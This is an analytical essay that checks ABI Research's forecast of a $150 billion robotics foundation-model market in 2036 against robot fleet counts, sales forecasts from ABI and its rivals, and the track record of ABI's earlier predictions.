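In 2025 ABI Research expected nearly 13 million commercial and industrial robots to be in circulation by 2030. At $12,000 per robot a year, owners would have to pay for foundation models on almost that many robots in 2036 for the market to reach $150 billion.

The best public counts of robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that collects sales figures from robot suppliers. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025, to 5 million. If that growth continues, there will be about 12.9 million at the end of 2036. Nearly all of them would need a $12,000 licence for the market to reach $150 billion, including welding robots that repeat one movement all day and don't need one.

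Counting robots outside factories makes the $150 billion forecast easier to reach. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries the federation's press release. If sales keep growing at that rate and each robot lasts five years, about 9 million will be in use at the end of 2036. Adding the industrial robots brings the total to 22 million, of which 57% would need the $12,000 licence to reach the forecast, or 91% if the licence were $7,500. The fleet could be larger, since the federation counted only 238 suppliers' sales and did not scale them up to the whole industry.

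Homes could account for far more robots. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million in 2025, so 50 million is possible. But most consumer robots are cheap household machines, and hardly anyone would pay $3,000 a year to run a robot vacuum cleaner. Renting 1X's NEO costs about $6,000 a year. At that price, 25 million NEOs would bring in $150 billion, but ABI doesn't expect a mass market for home humanoids before August 2036.

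The price also depends on where the robots are. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000, a little over a fifth. An average licence of $12,000 might be realistic in a US warehouse, where the alternative to a robot is a worker who costs $25 an hour or more. It is much less realistic as a world average, because wages are lower in China and Chinese customers can choose among several free or cheap models.

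There is enough work for 20 million robots. In the warehouse example, one robot did 2,400 hours' worth of human work a year. At that rate, 20 million would do the work of 24 million full-time employees, and several hundred million people work in manufacturing alone.

### ABI's 2025 forecast of robot sales

ABI's forecast of robot sales provides another test of the figure. The last column of this table shows the number of robots sold in 2030, calculated by dividing ABI's forecast sales revenue by its average prices for that year.

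| Type of robot | Sales in 2025 | Sales in 2030 | Average price in 2030 | Robots sold in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots | $30.0 billion | $75.4 billion | $37,272 | 2,022,000 |
| Industrial robots | $17.4 billion | $19.6 billion | $29,484 | 665,000 |
| Cobots | $1.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $27,714 | 254,000 |
| Humanoids | $0.07 billion | $6.5 billion | $38,100 | 172,000 |
| Exoskeletons | $0.85 billion | $2.2 billion | Not given | Not known |
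| Total | $50 billion | $111 billion | | About 3.1 million |

ABI forecast $24.5 billion of robot software for 2030. This seems to be in addition to the $111 billion, which ABI Research's *The Robotics Market Unveiled* describes as the hardware market. Mobile robots would account for 84% of the software, leaving only $3.9 billion for all other types of robot.

ABI's forecast for robot sales ends in 2030, so it can't be compared directly with the $150 billion figure for 2036. ABI gives a growth rate of 13.8% a year for all robots and 27.5% for cobots. If both rates continued to 2036, sales would reach about $240 billion for all robots and $30 billion for cobots.

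However, those growth rates are lower than the ones ABI's table implies. Sales of all robots rise from $44.87 billion in 2024 to $110.72 billion in 2030, which is 16.2% a year over six years. ABI seems to have spread the growth over seven years. At the table's rates, sales in 2036 would be $273 billion for all robots and $38 billion for cobots.

ABI has not published any such extension, and treating these sums as forecasts would be a mistake. The same method puts humanoid sales at $1.2 trillion in 2036, about five times the total for all robots, because at ABI's growth rate humanoid sales more than double every year. For the market as a whole, the method gives at least a rough idea of scale.

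### Which reading the sales forecast favours

If the $150 billion covers only models, customers in 2036 would spend 55% to 62% as much on models as on all new robots. ABI forecasts that sales of all robot software will equal 22% of hardware sales in 2030. At the same ratio, all robot software would bring in $53 billion to $60 billion in 2036, so $150 billion for foundation models alone would be at least two and a half times that.

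The figure is much easier to reach if it includes sales of the robots themselves. Sales of all robots and their software would then come to roughly $290 billion to $330 billion, and about half of that would have to go to robots with foundation models. That is still ambitious for a technology few customers use today, but robots sold in the 2030s could well include such a model as standard.

ABI's figures for single industries also fit this reading. Sales of industrial robots and cobots would reach $52 billion to $61 billion in 2036, and ABI's $30 billion for manufacturing is about half of that. If half of all mobile robots go to warehouses, ABI's $21 billion for warehousing is about a fifth of the spending on those robots. A lower share makes sense for warehouses because most of their robots only carry things and don't need a foundation model.

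The sales forecast therefore supports the widest reading, in which the $150 billion includes the robots themselves. It does not prove that reading, because ABI may have estimated $150 billion of possible licences and expect only a fraction of them to be sold. The 2025 forecast also leaves out drones and household robots, which ABI counts towards the $150 billion.

ABI Research expects cobots to lead the adoption of foundation models. But even if every cobot sold in 2036 ran a foundation model, total cobot sales of $30 billion to $38 billion would equal at most about a quarter of the $150 billion. Most of the money would have to come from other machines, and mobile robots are the only type in the 2025 forecast that already sells in large enough amounts.

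### How reliable the sales forecast is

For robot arms, ABI's numbers agree closely with those of the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values yearly installations of industrial robots at a record $16.7 billion, and ABI's figure for 2024 is $17.0 billion. ABI's forecast implies sales of 810,000 industrial robots and cobots in 2029. The federation, which counts cobots as industrial robots, forecasts 806,000. Installations in 2025 exceeded 600,000, slightly more than the 567,000 implied by ABI's forecast.

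ABI and the federation disagree widely about mobile robots. Dividing ABI's 2025 sales by its average price gives about 623,000 mobile robots, but the federation counted fewer than 250,000 professional service robots of all kinds, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Part of the gap comes from the federation's limited sample of suppliers. ABI also includes robots that run on rails inside automated storage systems, and the federation may classify those robots differently.

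Mobile robots make up 68% of the robot sales ABI forecasts for 2030, so the extension to 2036 depends mainly on the category with the least reliable count. If ABI has overestimated the number of mobile robots, the 2036 total would be smaller and the $150 billion would be a larger share of it.

### Growing from almost nothing

Skild AI's $100 million of run-rate revenue is a tempting starting point. Growth from $100 million to $150 billion in ten years takes

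(150,000 ÷ 100)^(1/10) − 1 = 1.08

or about 108% a year. Sales would have to more than double every year for a decade.

One company's revenue is only a rough base, though, because it leaves out other developers' sales but probably includes a lot of engineering work. If the $150 billion includes robots, the base should also include every robot sold with a foundation model. The end point is also uncertain because the $150 billion is a ceiling. The table shows the growth needed from three possible starting points to reach $150 billion, or $15 billion if customers bought a tenth of what they could.

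| Sales in 2026 | Yearly growth needed to reach $150 billion | Yearly growth needed to reach $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 108% | 65% |
| $500 million | 77% | 41% |
| $1 billion | 65% | 31% |

If the starting point is off by a factor of ten, the required growth rate changes considerably but is still very high. Even from $1 billion, sales would have to grow for ten years at more than twice the rate ABI states for cobots.

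Fast growth also makes the forecast very sensitive to delay. At 108% a year, a market of $100 million in 2026 would reach $3.9 billion in 2031, $72 billion in 2035 and $150 billion in 2036. If the market developed one year late, sales in 2036 would be $72 billion. A two-year delay would reduce them to $35 billion, less than a quarter of the forecast, even if ABI were right about the technology, the customers and the prices.

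### Rival forecasts and what they count

Other firms have published forecasts that look similar. MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Robots Market worth $70.56 billion by 2032* (2026) forecasts growth from $8.33 billion in 2026. DataM Intelligence's *Adaptive Robotics Market to Reach USD 122.74 Billion by 2035* (2026) forecasts growth from $11.07 billion in 2025. Berg Insight, whose forecast covers only humanoids, expects annual sales of 26 million robots worth $554 billion by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). The bank RBC Capital Markets puts the total addressable market for humanoids at $9 trillion by 2050, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026).

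These forecasts end in different years, so the last column of the table shows each one's estimated value in 2036, calculated from its own average growth rate.

| Forecaster | What the figure counts | Published forecast | Value in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | Possible sales linked to robotics foundation models | $150 billion in 2036 | $150 billion |
| MarketsandMarkets | Sales of AI robots | $71 billion in 2032 | $293 billion |
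| DataM Intelligence | Sales of adaptive robots | $123 billion in 2035 | $156 billion |
| Berg Insight | Sales of humanoids | $554 billion in 2040 | About $100 billion |
| RBC Capital Markets | Possible sales of humanoids | $9 trillion in 2050 | No starting figure |

(AZoRobotics gives 16,000 humanoids in 2026 as Berg Insight's starting point, with growth of 63.7% a year. That rate leads to 26 million only over fifteen years, so the starting point is probably 2025, and the estimate for 2036 assumes this.)

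The published sales forecasts of MarketsandMarkets, DataM Intelligence and Berg Insight differ by a factor of almost eight, but much of that difference comes from their being for different years. If all three were extended to 2036, they would differ by a factor of about three.

Different definitions explain much of the remaining difference. An AI robot can be an ordinary robot arm with a camera that recognises parts, and DataM's press release mentions autonomous forklifts among recent developments in adaptive robots. Neither machine needs a foundation model. The difference is clearest in the starting figures, since DataM's market was already worth $11 billion in 2025, while ABI describes a market that is mostly research and development in 2026.

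DataM's forecast of $156 billion in 2036 does not confirm ABI's $150 billion, because the two measure different things. DataM's number could be right even if no robotics foundation models were sold. DataM's market would also grow 14-fold from 2025, while ABI's would grow from almost nothing.

Even forecasts that use the same definition support each other less than one might expect, because forecasters read the same company announcements and federation statistics, and often each other's press releases. For example, DataM's release cites Agility Robotics' expansion to two more GXO warehouses as a sign of growing commercial use. If every forecaster gives weight to the same announcement, five optimistic forecasts contain little more information than one. Like ABI, other forecasters also tend to have customers who hope for a large market.

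The decimals in these figures also suggest far more precision than a ten-year forecast can have, because no one can predict a decade of growth to within one percentage point. If the adaptive robot market grew by 26.2% a year instead of DataM's 27.2%, it would be worth $113 billion in 2035, not $122.74 billion.

### Forecasts of humanoid sales in 2030

Humanoids allow a cleaner comparison, since several firms have forecast the number of robots sold in the same year.

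ABI's 2025 forecast of sales and prices implies only about 172,000 humanoids in 2030, a seventh of Bank of America's number. The bank expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 in 2030. A Chinese report summarised in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) projects 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030.

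The bank's forecast for 2030 is 2.4 times the one that TechNode reports. A factor of about 1.5 comes from its higher starting point (90,000 robots against 60,000), and another 1.6 from its faster growth (91% a year against 70%). The forecasts therefore differ almost as much on the current year's total as on growth over the next four years.

Even past sales are uncertain. The federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research put the number at 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and IDC put it at 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

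Size explains part of the gap. The federation counts humanoids taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out consumer and military models, while IDC includes small ones. Of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC attributes to the Chinese maker AgiBot, only 1,300 were full-size. Counts for individual companies also differ. Omdia credits Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025, but Unitree announced more than 5,500.

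The counts for the first half of 2026 are no closer to each other. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one research firm counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide and Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

The firms also differ on how the robots are used. The report in TechNode assigns more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) assigns 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that perform in shopping centres. Counterpoint's combined 18% is more useful for assessing ABI's forecast, which puts factories and warehouses first.

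### What became of earlier forecasts

Several of ABI's older forecasts have now reached their target year. ABI's *50,000 Warehouses to Use Robots by 2025 as Barriers to Entry Fall* (March 2019) predicted that over 4 million commercial robots would be at work in more than 50,000 warehouses by 2025, up from just under 4,000 warehouses in 2018.

Nobody has published a full count of warehouse robots, but the available figures suggest a much lower number. The International Federation of Robotics recorded nearly 113,000 sales of transport and logistics robots in 2023, up 35%, which implies about 84,000 in 2022. Its *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* gives 102,900 for 2024, and the federation recorded 117,500 in 2025. The four years add up to roughly 417,000, and Amazon's own fleet of a million brings the total to about 1.4 million.

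That total is an approximation. The federation strongly discourages combining its yearly reports, because the suppliers in the sample change. For example, it described the 102,900 sales in 2024 as growth of 14%, although it had reported a higher number the year before. Some robots from before 2022 were also still in use. Even so, the forecast could be right only if these counts missed another 2.6 million robots, which is very unlikely unless ABI counted much simpler machines as robots.

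ABI soon published numbers that were hard to reconcile with 4 million. In September 2021, its *Over Half Million Mobile Robots to be Shipped to Warehouses Globally* forecast that yearly shipments would pass 500,000 only in 2030, after growing by almost 40% a year. Working backwards, this gives about 24,000 robots in 2021 and 265,000 in the five years to 2025. The 2021 forecast may have been too low, because ABI's 2025 figures imply more than 300,000 mobile robots for moving materials in that year alone, about three times what the earlier forecast suggests.

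ABI's forecast for self-driving cars missed by far more. In April 2018, ABI predicted that 8 million consumer cars shipped in 2025 would have at least Level 3 automation (ABI Research, 2018). On the 0-to-5 scale engineers use for automated driving, a Level 2 car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver can hand over control in certain conditions, and at Level 5 the car needs no driver.

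In 2025 only a few consumer cars offered Level 3, mainly expensive ones such as the Mercedes S-Class and the BMW 7 Series, and only on certain roads in a few countries. Probably fewer than 100,000 cars were sold with the feature, or about 1% of the forecast.

The industry had begun to change direction within a year of the forecast. In early 2019 ABI Research reported that suppliers were scaling down their complex self-driving systems to build better driver assistance, and it expected 26 million cars with some form of Level 2 in 2022. Carmakers had found a simpler product they could sell sooner. Robot buyers might also choose simpler products. A fixed program with a good camera can handle many jobs that would otherwise need a foundation model, and each such sale adds to the robot market but not to ABI's $150 billion.

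ABI's forecast for humanoids in 2025, by contrast, was too low. In July 2025, ABI put that year's sales at $70 million and the average price at $135,400, or about 517 robots. The federation's count of 7,000, the lowest published, is more than 13 times that, and IDC's 18,000 is about 35 times.

A narrow definition can't explain the whole error. ABI expected most humanoids to work in entertainment, so it did not leave out robots that only perform. The average price was a large part of the problem. IDC put total sales in 2025 at $440 million, or about $24,400 per robot, less than a fifth of ABI's average price. Chinese companies had started to sell small, cheap humanoids in large numbers. ABI's revenue forecast was too low by a factor of about six. Full-size humanoids alone brought in 41.6% of IDC's total, or $183 million, 2.6 times ABI's figure for humanoids of every size.

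Three forecasts are too few to calculate how often ABI is wrong, especially since these are easy ones to check. But ABI expected self-driving cars too early and underestimated how many humanoids manufacturers could build and sell. The number of robots in use, N, could therefore grow faster through 2036 than ABI expects, while the share that needs a foundation model, s, grows more slowly.

Humanoids already show this pattern. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 did no productive work. Research institutions bought them, as did companies that used them to generate training data. Carmakers, which were among the first to try humanoids, had at most a few dozen in each plant.
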